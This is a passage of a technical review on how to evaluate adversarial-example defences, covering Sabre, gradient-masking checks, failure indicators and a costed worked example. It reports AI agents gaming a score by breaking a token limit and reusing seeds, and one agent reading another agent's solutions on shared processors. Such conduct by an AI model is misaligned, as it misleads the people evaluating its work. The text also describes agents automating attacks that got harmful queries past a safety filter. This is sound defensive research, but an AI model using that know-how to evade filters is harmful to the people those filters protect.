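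### Agents in 2026

The 2025 scores are now a poor guide to what agents can do. A March 2026 archive of the benchmark's log page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 2026, Talluri named the gap between teaching-style and real code as an open problem, but relied on the scores from March 2025. In a related field, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as a step change over earlier models in turning software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Breaking an image defence takes different mathematics, but much of the difficulty in 2025 was with running and rewriting code.

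More direct evidence comes from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave agents more than 30 existing gradient attacks, the results of those attacks, and a program that tested each new attack under a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote and revised the algorithms that search for harmful prompts, not the prompts themselves.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that filters unsafe messages. The best existing attack got 47.5% of 40 new harmful queries past the filter. Claude Opus 4.6 produced attacks that succeeded on 75% and 80% of the queries in two independent runs.

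In another experiment, the agents developed attacks that force a model to output a random string of tokens. Panfilov and colleagues then tried these attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The last row shows the best existing attack after its settings were tuned automatically.

| Agent | Loss on new random strings (lower is better) | Success against Meta-SecAlign-70B |
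|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 92% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.64 | not given |
| None (tuned existing attack) | 2.45 | 82% |

The agents had never worked on Meta-SecAlign, so the 100% came from a stronger general attack. The filter experiment is closer to a custom attack, because the agent developed its algorithm on the target model.

Most of the improvement came from combining existing methods and adjusting their settings. Shared attack code was important. On one model, Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 with the full collection of attacks, but only 2.12 when it began with GCG alone, even though it could search the internet. Yao and colleagues' tool also depends on a stock of known parts. An agent can write new code as well, and the Claude agent added some new ways to escape when a search got stuck.

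The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is therefore no longer tenable. Agents may still be unable to reliably break every fragile defence that a skilled person could. This is still unsettled, because *Claudini* did not test a broad range of defences and AutoAdvExBench lacks current scores.

### What an attack costs

In March 2025 the AutoAdvExBench agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At the lower price, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts on all 51 real defences cost about $26, or roughly $3 to $4 for each defence broken. Yao and colleagues' search, run on one consumer graphics card with its usual settings, took between 40 minutes and 17 hours per defence.

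Automated attacks are so cheap that researchers can hardly justify publishing a defence without running one against it. Panfilov and colleagues go further and argue that surviving agent-written attacks should be the minimum requirement for a credible claim of robustness. This is a reasonable minimum, but survival proves little if the agent was weak or never got the code to run.

Agents can also save time with ready-made attacks. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes one operator whose agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. However, a full assessment takes days. The agent's underlying model also sometimes refused to help with a legitimate test because it classified the operator's aim as harmful.

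### Comparing defences that faced different attacks

Suppose an agent writes one attack that leaves defence X with 30% accuracy and another that leaves defence Y with 40%. Y may be more robust, or the agent may have written a stronger attack for X. Evaluators could reduce this uncertainty by running both attacks on both defences, where the code allows it, and counting an image as lost if either attack succeeds. They could also repeat the agent's work from scratch. The two runs of Opus 4.6 against the safety filter produced very different algorithms, but their results differed by only two of the 40 queries.

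An evaluator can at least put the same effort into attacking every defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows the attacker up to ten rounds against each defence and carries nothing over from one defence to the next. The limit on attempts is therefore the same for every defence, though the attacker may still understand some defences better than others.

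The number of rounds and the choice of attacker affect the result as much as ε does for images. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) paired three attacking models with three defending ones. Attack success rates were 0–1% after one round and 7.9–16.8% after 15. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but made three times as many attempts. A report therefore needs to name the attacking model and its budget. For example, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) specifies that its attacker was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with six rewrites of each injection.

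An evaluation should also report results from weak attackers. The defence paper *APEX* (2026) tried the automated attacker from *AutoDojo* in one setting, found that it hardly improved on the original attacks, and left that setting out of its adaptive tests. The paper explains the omission, but readers still cannot compare the result with those of other defences that faced the same attacker.

### Checking that the attack stayed within the rules

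For images, a short program can check that every change stays within the perturbation budget. The evaluator should keep the original images, the labels and a clean copy of the defence where the agent cannot edit them, and score the agent's finished images there. If the defence is randomised, the evaluator should also run it afresh on those images.

In *Claudini*, an agent running GPT-5.5 discovered that a Claude agent was using the same graphics processors, read its solutions and began to build on them. Panfilov and colleagues wanted to compare the agents, so they stopped the run and went back to an earlier point. For someone judging a defence, however, a copied attack is as valid as an original one if it stays within the threat model.

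For text, the evaluator has to fix the malicious instruction and the test for success. In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026), an attacking model writes code that repackages a fixed malicious instruction. The researchers run the repackaged attack in an isolated environment, and a fixed program checks whether it worked. The attacking model therefore cannot succeed by choosing an easier goal.

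The test program also has to enforce limits, because agents under pressure to improve a score will break them. After about 95 attempts on the safety filter, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to lengthen the attack string beyond the permitted 30 tokens, search for lucky random seeds and start from its previous best string. The training loss fell sharply, but the attacks did no better on new queries. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that the rules allowed. In the random-string task, it put the desired output into the starting input and achieved a very low loss of 0.04 on new strings. Against Meta-SecAlign, the same method did worse than the tuned existing attack.

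## Sabre and the tests that reveal a failed attack

Several tests can help to show whether an attack failed through its own faults or because the model is robust.

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defence that filters an image's spatial frequencies and rebuilds the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, five years after DEEPSEC appeared there. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) then showed that changing one line of the evaluation code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

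### One line of code

The line wrapped Sabre's cleaning step in a function called BPDAWrapper, which applied BPDA, apparently replacing the step with the identity function on the backward pass. Carlini deleted the wrapper, so the backward pass ran through the cleaning step itself.

Sabre's cleaning step already had a useful gradient, and the wrapper replaced it with a worse one. A much simpler filter shows how this can ruin an attack. Suppose the filter replaces two neighbouring pixels, a and b, with their average, and the attacker's loss is three times the first cleaned pixel minus the second. Both cleaned pixels equal (a + b)/2, so the loss is

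3(a + b)/2 − (a + b)/2 = a + b

The true gradient is 1 for each pixel, so an ℓ∞ attack should raise both. When the identity stands in for the filter, the computed gradient is 3 for a and −1 for b. The attack therefore raises a by ε and lowers b by ε, which leaves the average and the loss unchanged. More steps do not help, because the filter removes the change each time.

### The warning in the published results

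Readers could tell from the published results, without the code, that Sabre's evaluation had failed. In his blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini points to a plot in which Sabre keeps over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. At that budget no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy with ten digits. The routine check is to raise the budget until the attack has to succeed. Diallo and Patras had in effect run this check and published the result, but neither they nor the reviewers acted on it.

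It was just as suspicious that Sabre was more accurate under attack (94%) than on unaltered images (83%). Its developers replied that the defence removes noise and so improves accuracy. But in that case, an attack that returned every image unchanged would have been stronger than the one they used.

Reviewers at the same conference had missed a similar error the year before. They accepted a defence against which attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by 2.5, although pixel values run from 0 to 1.

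### Three versions, three breaks

When Carlini reported the fault, the authors said their first code release had been incomplete and sent a new one. The new code contained a component the paper had not described, which rounds pixel values more coarsely as ε grows. Under its formula, an ε of 8/255 rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and an ε of 0.3 rounds it to 0 or 1. Rounding does spoil gradients, so this step needed a BPDA wrapper, which the new evaluation lacked. Carlini added one, again by changing one line, and broke the defence.

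The authors said they had left such details out of the paper for lack of space and because they were not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that the defence should have withstood attack without the new component if it was not essential, and that the paper should have described the component if it was.

They told him another fix was coming. He wrote to them six times in six weeks, asked the conference's programme chairs for help, and published his attack on 6 May 2024 without having seen the fix. It arrived about three weeks later and changed some 300 lines, and he broke this version of the defence by disabling one line.

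AI agents have since broken two of the three versions of Sabre that Carlini and colleagues included in AutoAdvExBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of the original from 99.8% to 3.1% and that of version 3 from 87.9% to 18.6%. No agent broke version 2. If that is the version with the rounding step, the result fits the agents' general failure against obfuscated gradients.

### Five signs of gradient masking

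*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs of masked gradients, and the check at a large ε tests for one of them. A competent attack should not produce any of these results.

1. **Single-step attacks beat iterative ones.** PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local optimum. But if the gradient is zero everywhere, both attacks fail equally and the comparison looks normal.
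2. **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** A white-box attacker may use any black-box method, so worse results with full access mean that the gradients are misleading. A black-box attack that is itself weak, or has too few queries, will not reveal this.
3. **Unbounded attacks fall short of 100%.** As in AttackBench, this means that the search is failing. An attack can still pass by destroying the picture while missing every small change that would have worked.
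4. **Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail.** The paper suggests trying 100,000 points or more within the budget. If random points include an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is poor. Finding none means little, because adversarial examples can be rare. If they make up one millionth of the allowed region, 100,000 draws will find one only about 10% of the time.
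5. **A larger ε does not help.** If success does not rise with ε, as in one of DEEPSEC's tests, the attack is at fault. But success can also rise smoothly for a bad attack. If an attack always needs changes four times as large as necessary, its curve has a normal shape but understates the danger at every ε.

Researchers often use the second sign. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found black-box attacks that were stronger than white-box AutoAttack on both the anti-adversary defence and the stable neural ODE, and concluded that both mask their gradients.

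Treating the absence of the sign as good news is riskier. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports attack success rates of 24.3% for Square Attack and 18.7% for HopSkipJump, both black-box attacks, and 31.5% for BPDA combined with EOT. The paper concludes from this consistency that the robustness is genuine, but three weak attacks can also produce consistent results. The BPDA attack was limited to 50 queries, so it could take only five steps if it averaged ten draws per step.

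### A defence that shows none of the signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* warned that its list of signs might not cover every case, but many researchers began to treat the absence of those signs as proof that a defence did not obfuscate gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample, parametric noise injection. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its inventors had checked for all five signs and found none.

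Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, with one layer-wide noise setting for the weights:

| Network and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without noise, PGD | 50.94% |
| With noise, PGD | 60.60% |
| With noise, PGD averaged over 25 draws | 44.50% |

The noise seemed to add almost ten points but actually removed more than six. Every other variant Popovic and colleagues tried, including those on a different architecture, also scored below the network without noise once PGD averaged its gradients. They take the clean result on the five checks from the original paper and did not repeat all five on their own networks. But PGD beat FGSM on every network they tested, so the first sign was absent there too.

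They recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, but accept that even this will miss some cases. The signs also don't show how strongly a network masks its gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises most such tests for returning only a yes or no, and proposes measuring the strength of the masking.

### Indicators of attack failure

The five signs come from comparing the final results of attacks. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) instead monitor the attack while it runs and link each kind of failure to a remedy.

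| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later point that fails | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps or a different step size |
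| Transfer failure | The result fools the stand-in model but not the real defence | A better stand-in or loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | A different loss |

For example, if the loss rises from 1 to 3 over 100 steps, with the last ten adding 0.1, those ten steps account for 5% of the improvement. Under the fourth indicator, the evaluator should then run the attack for more steps.

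Evaluators check the first two indicators on a few images before running the full attack, because the other checks don't help if the gradients are useless. After the attack, they check the next three. If these reveal no problem and the attack still fails, they remove the limit on ε. Some of the remedies are mechanical, but the last two require someone to understand the defence.

Pintor and colleagues found that silent success was a fault in the libraries themselves, present in the PGD code of CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. When they repeated the original k-winners-take-all evaluation, the fault affected 23% of the images.

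They re-tested seven defences on 100 images each, first with the original attack and then with the remedies:

| Defence | Main problems found | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success | 32% | 0% |
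| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation | 48% | 0% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (one detector) | Incomplete optimisation | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a layer that misleads gradients | Unavailable gradients, then transfer failure | 85% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

The corrections range from 32 to 94 percentage points. They don't show how often published evaluations are wrong, because Pintor and colleagues chose mostly defences that others had already broken. Deep neural rejection was the exception, and some of its inventors helped re-test it. As a control, Pintor and colleagues ran PGD on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Neither run triggered any indicator, and accuracy under attack was 0% and 48% respectively.

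On k-winners-take-all, two indicators stayed active after the remedies, which meant that the robust accuracy of 9% was still too high. This was correct, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the robust accuracy of a network of this type to 0.16% by using ten times as many sample points per step.

False alarms are harder to rule out. Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six respected defences, and against each one it failed on some images even without a limit on ε. They call all six evaluations unreliable. This was justified for the detector by Stutz and colleagues, because a hand-written attack had cut its accuracy to 31.6%. The other five are adversarially trained classifiers, a type whose measured accuracy on RobustBench has barely fallen under stronger attacks. For these models, the alarm justifies little more than trying another loss, because an attack that gets stuck far from the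 original image may still search well within 8/255.

An unconstrained attack would presumably have failed on Sabre, given the defence's accuracy at ε = 0.5. The first indicator would probably have missed the fault, because the wrapper returned a nonzero gradient.

### Planting an example for the attack to find

It is easier to judge a search when the evaluator knows that there is something to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, therefore change the defended model so that every image has at least one adversarial example within the budget, and run the original attack on it. For each image, the test works as follows:

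1. Draw about a thousand random points well inside the allowed region, and usually one point on its edge.
2. Run all of them through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the inner points, including the original image, in one class and the edge point in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the attack on this two-class model, starting from the original image.

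The edge point is now an adversarial example by construction. The rest of the network is unchanged, so whatever spoiled the gradients in the original defence should spoil them here too. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

The test is too easy if the new model assigns half of the allowed region to the wrong class, because any attack will then pass. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues also try random points and compare their success rate with the attack's. They make the test harder by adding more inner points or moving the decision boundary closer to the planted example. As the test for one defence got harder, PGD and APGD began to fail, while FAB still found an example every time. Against the real defence, PGD had left 32.32% accuracy, APGD 8.16% and FAB 0.71%, so the test correctly identified the strongest attack.

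Detectors require two tests. In the regular test, the planted example also gets past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector was tuned for a different task and may reject almost nothing. In the inverted test, the attack must find an example that the detector flags. A sound attack has to pass both tests.

### Eleven failures out of thirteen

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences. For eleven of them, the original attack failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven, and the test led to the first known breaks of the other two.

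- The attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues found the planted example for only 4% of the images. The evaluation code had left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, so the model changed during the attack. Freezing them and increasing PGD from 20 to 75 steps raised the score to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.
- The attack on ML-LOO, a detector by Yang and colleagues, scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one because it ignored the detector. A new attack that also matched the features of an ordinary image scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

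Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-example test. In the evaluation of EMPIR, the attack pushed each image away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class. When the model was already wrong, the attack could correct the model's mistake. The test can't detect this flaw because its two-class model always classifies the starting image correctly. For the other defence, the test was too easy, and random points succeeded more than 75% of the time.

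An attack can fail the test and still break a defence. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defences also scored below 95%, so even better attacks may exist.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof. A referee can reject a proof by finding a faulty step, without proving the opposite, but critics of a defence usually have to produce adversarial examples. The researchers argue that a failed test should be enough to set a robustness claim aside. Under that rule, the impossible figure at ε = 0.5 would have been enough to reject Sabre's evaluation, and Sabre's authors would have had to fix it before anyone wrote an attack.

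### Passing is not proof

Passing these tests does not prove that a model is robust. An attack can find a planted example in a two-class problem and still miss the natural ones in a ten-class problem. The indicators detect only known kinds of failure. Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which can find bugs but cannot show that none remain.

Even when an attack passes every test, the evaluator still needs to try a stronger one. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that AutoAttack succeeded on at most 52% of CIFAR-100 images against that defence, while an adaptive attack built from known techniques succeeded on more than 85%. The paper also recommends saving the adversarial examples to disk and scoring them with a separate script that loads only the original defence and data. This guards against attacks that seem to succeed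 only because their code has altered the model.

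## How to choose an attack suite

An evaluator can combine the tools and checks from the earlier cases into one procedure:

1. Write down the threat model, including how to score random choices and rejected inputs.
2. List every component of the defence, and note which ones are non-differentiable, random, iterative or detectors.
3. Run a standard suite, so that others can compare the result with published ones.
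4. Run the failure tests, which show whether an attack failed through its own faults.
5. Write a custom attack wherever a component or a failed test calls for one.
6. Count an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it.

Most of these steps follow the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues. They warn readers not to apply its checklist mechanically, because a worthless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences do not. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) objects that the guide relies mainly on human experience, so results obtained with it may not reflect a model's true robustness. A standard suite reduces that dependence, but the fifth step still needs a person or a capable AI agent who understands the defence.

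The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also writes in its report AI 100-2 that developers need to test defences against strong adaptive attacks, and refers to published guidelines for the details. The report's definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive attacks, so an evaluator who hides a detector from the attacker should not call the test white-box.

### Settle the claim first

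A threat model makes a defence's claim falsifiable and limits what counts as a break. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that uses larger changes may reveal something useful, but it does not refute the claim.

The threat model must also list anything the attacker does not know. Carlini and colleagues say that a secret must be replaceable and that an attacker must not be able to extract it with queries. A random choice that the defence makes afresh for each input qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to the network's outputs does not, because an attacker can compare the expected and observed outputs and subtract the difference.

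For some inputs, a norm is the wrong way to limit an attacker's changes. An altered malware file must still work as malware, and NIST notes that attacks designed for images often produce infeasible examples in such settings. An evaluator who runs a library's PGD attack on a malware detector's input features may count attacks as successful even when nobody could build the corresponding files.

### Match the attack to the defence

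The table gives the least demanding test that suits each property. A defence with several properties needs all the corresponding tests, preferably combined in one attack.

| Property of the defence | Least test | When built-in attacks stop being enough |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, with ordinary gradients | AutoAttack | Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, or a failure test raises an alarm |
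| Non-differentiable step that returns a similar image | APGD using BPDA with the identity, plus Square Attack | The step mixes neighbouring pixels, or replayed examples do better |
| Non-differentiable step that changes the format | The same attack with a stand-in written for that format | At once, unless the library includes that stand-in |
| Sudden jumps inside the network | Square Attack with many random starts | Accuracy keeps falling as the number of queries rises |
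| Random choices | PGD with EOT, doubling the draws until accuracy stops falling | The library cannot reproduce the randomness, or the gradient stays too noisy |
| Iterative cleaning of the input | PGD with EOT through the whole process, using checkpointing | Usually at once, because somebody has to write and check the gradient code |
| Detector | An attack that must fool the classifier and pass the detector | At once, because the loss depends on the detector |
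| Inputs that must obey rules, such as programs | A search limited to valid inputs | At once, unless the library knows the rules |
| Language-model filter or agent | A fixed prompt set, plus an automated search | The search fails, or its successes exploit the judge |

AutoAttack is a poor choice for randomised defences. When Sitawarin and colleagues attacked networks that apply random transformations, AutoAttack with ten draws per step did much worse than an ordinary EOT attack. One cause, which Buntender identifies in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified copy of the software, is that AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from a single run, even though the next run may give a different answer.

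For deterministic defences, an evaluator can save time during development by running only part of AutoAttack. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?*, counted forward and backward passes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, adding one attack at a time. These are their results for an adversarially trained network and for one that masks its gradients, both under ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255:

| Attacks run | Passes per image, adversarially trained | Attack success rate | Passes per image, masked gradients | Attack success rate |
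|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 196 | 28.6% | 142 | 64.3% |
| + targeted APGD | 1,440 | 32.2% | 629 | 75.6% |
| + FAB | 3,290 | 32.2% | 1,267 | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 6,683 | 32.2% | 1,818 | 86.5% |

On the first network, the two versions of APGD found every adversarial example that the full suite found, with about a fifth of the passes. On the second, Square Attack added almost 11 points. The two APGD attacks are therefore enough for comparing drafts of an ordinary network, but the final test should include Square Attack, because nobody knows beforehand whether the gradients are sound. Melis and colleagues also found that EOT made little difference, but this is not evidence about randomised defences, because their networks came from RobustBench, which accepts only deterministic ones.

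### A worked example: JPEG, random cropping and a detector

Suppose a defence for 32 × 32 colour images works as follows:

1. It compresses the image as a JPEG and decompresses it.
2. It cuts out a 28 × 28 window at a random position. There are five horizontal and five vertical offsets, so 25 possible windows.
3. An ordinary network, trained without adversarial examples, sorts the window into one of ten classes.
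4. A small second network reads the classifier's last hidden layer and computes a score d. The defence rejects the input if d is positive, which happens for 5% of unaltered images.

The attacker knows all of this except which window the defence will draw. The budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞, and the attacker submits each image once. The attack succeeds if the defence accepts the image and misclassifies it.

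An evaluator can run APGD from any library, unchanged, on the bare classifier with the window fixed at the centre. The attack should fool the classifier on almost every image. If it doesn't, the evaluator has to fix that before adding anything else.

Once the evaluator has wrapped the JPEG step with BPDA, AutoAttack's software also runs unchanged on that step and the classifier together, with the window still fixed and no detector. This shows whether the compression adds any robustness to the bare classifier. The result does not belong beside RobustBench's figures, because the full defence breaks that leaderboard's rules.

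#### The stand-in for JPEG

By default, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox would use the identity as the stand-in for the JPEG step. Whether this is right depends on how the stand-in treats rounding. JPEG separates brightness from colour, converts each 8 × 8 block into frequencies, divides these by fixed numbers and rounds the results. Decompression reverses every step except the rounding. If the stand-in treats rounding as the identity, the other steps cancel and the whole operation becomes the identity too.

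Many JPEG encoders, however, also halve the colour resolution by averaging colour over 2 × 2 blocks of pixels. Decoding does not reverse this step, so if the attack uses the plain identity as its stand-in, the averaging can undo the attack's changes, as the filter did in the Sabre example. A better stand-in leaves brightness unchanged and averages colour over the same blocks.

The evaluator can check the stand-in by taking one small step along its gradient on each of a few hundred images and measuring the real loss. These steps should raise the loss much more often than random steps of the same size. If they don't, the rounding is probably erasing most of the change, and the evaluator should try larger steps or another stand-in.

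#### The number of draws

With only 25 windows, the attack can compute the gradient for every window and take the exact average instead of sampling at random. Drawing 25 windows at random would take as much computation but cover only about 16 different ones on average, because some would repeat.

Larger images make this impractical. A 224 × 224 window in a 256 × 256 image has 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions, so the attack has to sample. Let μ be the average of one gradient entry over the windows and σ its standard deviation. The average of k draws has the right sign about 90% of the time when

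k = (1.28 · σ/μ)²

With the ratio from the earlier table of draws, where σ is five times μ, this gives 41 draws per step.

#### The detector in the loss

No library attack includes this detector, so the loss needs custom code. For one window, let m be the logit of a chosen wrong class minus the highest other logit. The attack succeeds on that window when m is positive and d is negative. The loss m − d can score a failed attack higher than a successful one. An image with m = 10 and d = 3 scores 7, though the detector rejects it, while an image with m = 1 and d = −1 succeeds and scores 2.

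The minimum of the two conditions avoids this problem:

loss for one window = min(m/a, −d/b, 1)

Here a and b put the two terms on the same scale; they are the typical sizes of m and d on unaltered images. The loss is positive exactly when the attack succeeds on that window. If a and b are both 1, the two images above score −3 and 1.

The cap of 1 matters when the attack averages the loss over the windows. Without it, one window with a loss of 30 and 24 failures at −1 each would average +0.24. With the cap, the average is −0.92. One window with a very low loss can still outweigh many successes, so the attack should optimise the average but save the image that fools the most windows.

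A second custom attack changes the image until its hidden-layer activations match those of a genuine image from another class, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend for detectors. This detector uses only that layer, so it would classify a close match as normal.

#### The order of work and the failure tests

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to hold the randomness fixed until the attack succeeds, then bring it back gradually. Here the evaluator would start with one window and no detector, then add the detector, and finally add the other 24 windows. If the attack begins to fail after one of these additions, the evaluator knows to look for the cause there.

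For a defence that uses a detector, the evaluator should raise ε from the routine check's 0.5 to 1, because the detector may rightly reject the uniform grey square that ε = 0.5 allows. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace the original with a genuine image of another class. The detector accepts about 95% of these, and the attacker can choose one that it accepts, so a sound attack should succeed on nearly every image.

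Square Attack provides another check, using the new loss averaged over all 25 windows. If it succeeds on images where the gradient attack fails, the JPEG stand-in is the first thing to investigate.

#### Scoring

After each attack, the evaluator runs 25 forward passes per image, one per window, to find the exact share of windows on which the attack fools the defence. Suppose three attacks on one image succeed on 10, 18 and 22 windows. The evaluator keeps the third result. The defence classifies the image correctly or rejects it on the other 3 windows, so the image counts as 12% robust. The robust accuracy is the average of these shares over all test images, including those the classifier gets wrong before any attack.

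If the threat model allowed repeated submissions, fooling the defence on a single window would be enough for the attack to succeed on that image. When the defence samples its windows, the evaluator should score the chosen attack on newly sampled ones.

### What the example costs

An image that survives all of AutoAttack takes about 9,700 passes. Each APGD step takes a forward and a backward pass, so the untargeted 100-step run takes 200 passes and the nine targeted runs take 1,800. Measurements by Melis and colleagues imply that FAB takes about three passes per step, or 2,700 for its nine targets. Square Attack adds 5,000 forward passes.

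The custom attack needs 25 forward and 25 backward passes at each step, one pair for every window. Running 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes takes 50 × 100 × 9 = 45,000 passes per image.

The times below assume 2,600 passes per second, the speed at which Melis and colleagues ran the two APGD attacks against a common CIFAR-10 network on one RTX A6000 graphics processor.

| Test | Passes per image | Images | Total passes | Time |
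|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on the bare classifier | 200 | 1,000 | 0.2 million | 1 minute |
| AutoAttack, fixed window, no detector | 9,700 | 1,000 | 9.7 million | 1.0 hours |
| Custom attack, 25 windows, nine targets | 45,000 | 1,000 | 45 million | 4.8 hours |
| The same with ten random starts | 450,000 | 100 | 45 million | 4.8 hours |
| The same with twice the steps | 90,000 | 100 | 9 million | 1.0 hours |
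| Matching the hidden layer of three genuine images | 15,000 | 1,000 | 15 million | 1.6 hours |
| Square Attack with the new loss | 125,000 | 100 | 12.5 million | 1.3 hours |
| Total | | | 136.4 million | 14.6 hours |

These are upper limits, because an attack can stop once it fools all 25 windows. Croce and colleagues timed four AutoAttack runs at between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on an older processor, and the total here is close to the longest of them. An attack that used one random window per step would need only 1,800 passes per image for the nine targets, but its gradient would be much noisier.

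The tests with ten starts and with twice the steps check whether the main attack has converged. If either test noticeably lowers accuracy on its 100 images, the evaluator should use the stronger setting on all 1,000. Using ten starts for all of them would take about 48 hours. With 1,000 images, a result near 50% has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, which is small enough to tell a working defence from a broken one.

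### Who should do the work

Carlini and colleagues want a defence's authors to try as hard as they can to break their own work, imagining an attacker who will take as long as necessary. They see little reason to limit the number of attack steps, since few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Taken literally, this standard sets no limit on how much testing is required, and they cite one case in which an attack needed a million steps.

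The fixed minimum test that Croce and Hein propose requires less expert judgement from authors than the separate attack that Tramèr and colleagues want for each defence.

Relying on outsiders to test defences has not worked well either. RobustML, a website that preceded RobustBench, relied entirely on researchers to submit attacks on published defences, and Croce and colleagues report that too few did. For RobustBench, they run the tests on their research groups' own processors. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

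The time outsiders spend re-implementing defences suggests that authors should release working code. In the 2018 study of nine defences, the researchers spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as attacking them. At that ratio, if an attack takes one day, working code cuts an outsider's job from six days to one. The authors already have the code, so releasing it takes them little effort. However, when Croce and Hein asked for models to test, several authors did not reply or could not supply them.

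A reasonable minimum for authors is therefore working code, a standard suite, the failure tests and at least one custom attack for each component that needs it. Each custom attack should run until doubling its steps, starts and draws no longer changes the result, rather than for a fixed number of hours. With AI agents, a first attempt at a custom attack now takes little effort.

Independent evaluators should then write a second attack, even if the first looks thorough, because authors benefit when their defence scores well. They cannot do this for every paper, so they should start with defences that other researchers build on or that companies plan to use. Independent testing matters most when a certificate depends on the result. Cinà and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and warn that a flawed attack could make a certificate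 invalid.

### What to publish

Others can repeat a test only if they have the same defence, images and attacks. A paper should come with:

- **The threat model.** Include the norm, ε, the attacker's goal and knowledge, any secrets, and the scoring rule for random choices and rejected inputs.
- **The exact trained model and its code.** A retrained copy may behave differently. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a one-line script that runs the whole defence on an input, which may differ from the faster code that authors use for their own tests.
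- **Software versions.** Croce and colleagues found that changing the versions of PyTorch and its image library altered one model's accuracy on unaltered images by up to 0.16 points.
- **The test images.** If the test uses a sample, list which images it contains.
- **Accuracy on unaltered images.** For a detector, add a curve showing how many adversarial and how many unaltered images it rejects at each threshold.
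- **Every attack's settings.** Give the library and version, loss, steps, step size, random starts, draws, stand-ins and passes per image, and explain how the authors chose them.
- **Accuracy at several values of ε.** Continue until the attack succeeds on every image, so that readers can spot impossible results.
- **The adversarial examples and the result for each image.** Readers can then combine them with the results of a new attack without rerunning the old ones.
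- **Repeated runs where chance matters.** On four deterministic models, Croce and colleagues found that AutoAttack's result varied by less than 0.02 points (one standard deviation) between random seeds, so one run is enough there. A random defence needs several.

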